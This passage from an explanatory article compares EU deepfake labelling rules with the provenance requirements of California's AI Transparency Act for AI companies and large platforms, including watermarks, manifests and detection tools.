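The EU's rule on visible labels applies mainly to deepfakes and exempts people who post them for purely personal reasons. It is narrower than EBU's description, which says all AI-generated content in the EU has needed a label since 2 August. Platforms come under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which lists prominent labels for deepfakes as one way for very large platforms to reduce risks, though Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that this isn't a direct obligation. The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that labels stay with content when people share it again, but in the September audit, most platforms' labels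 were lost on resharing.

### What California requires

California's AI Transparency Act requires more of the information in a manifest. Legislators passed it in 2024 and amended it in 2025, and its main rules took effect on 2 August 2026. They apply to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available in the state.

These companies must put a "latent disclosure", which people can't see but software can read, into every image, video and audio recording their systems create. As far as is feasible and reasonable, it must convey the company's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. The company can include this information directly or through a link to a permanent website. A watermark that leads to a stored manifest fits the link option well, because the watermark only has to hold a key.

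A watermark that only shows which company made an image would not include everything on this list. Companies can put the remaining details in the manifest, but platforms often strip it. Whether the company has then done enough depends on what a court considers feasible.

The law also requires each company to offer a free public detection tool, which may explain why several appeared in the summer of 2026. The tool has to report the provenance data it finds about the system, but not personal data about the user. Because public detectors can help attackers, the law allows reasonable limits on access for security, so daily limits like Google's may be acceptable.

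The hardest requirement to meet is that the latent disclosure be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent it is technically feasible". Without the final clause, nobody could currently comply, because ordinary uploads strip metadata and researchers have removed faint watermarks almost every time by regenerating the picture.

Young and colleagues argue that laws should promote methods that are ready to use, and that lawmakers should expect more only as research and large-scale deployment advance. By that standard, California's wording sets the goal too high, and what companies must actually do depends mostly on the feasibility clause. A court could reasonably ask whether a watermark survives compression, resizing and moderate crops, but it couldn't expect one to survive every determined attacker. A company that promised users such a watermark would mislead them.

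From 1 January 2027, the law will also cover large online platforms, including social networks, search engines and file-sharing services with more than two million monthly users. They will have to detect provenance data that follows widely adopted standards, tell users when that data reliably shows that AI made or substantially altered the content, and let users inspect the data. They may not knowingly strip it where keeping it is technically feasible.

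If platforms comply, far fewer images will need a lookup. But the duties cover data embedded in or attached to the content. They don't clearly require a platform to search a repository for a manifest that was lost before the upload, as it would be in a screenshot of the flood picture.

Keeping the manifest also isn't enough if the platform resizes the picture, because the old hard binding won't match the new file, and readers' software would have to reject the manifest even though it is complete. The platform would have to sign a new manifest for each version and include the original as an ingredient, much as IPTC advises publishers to do with images on their own websites.
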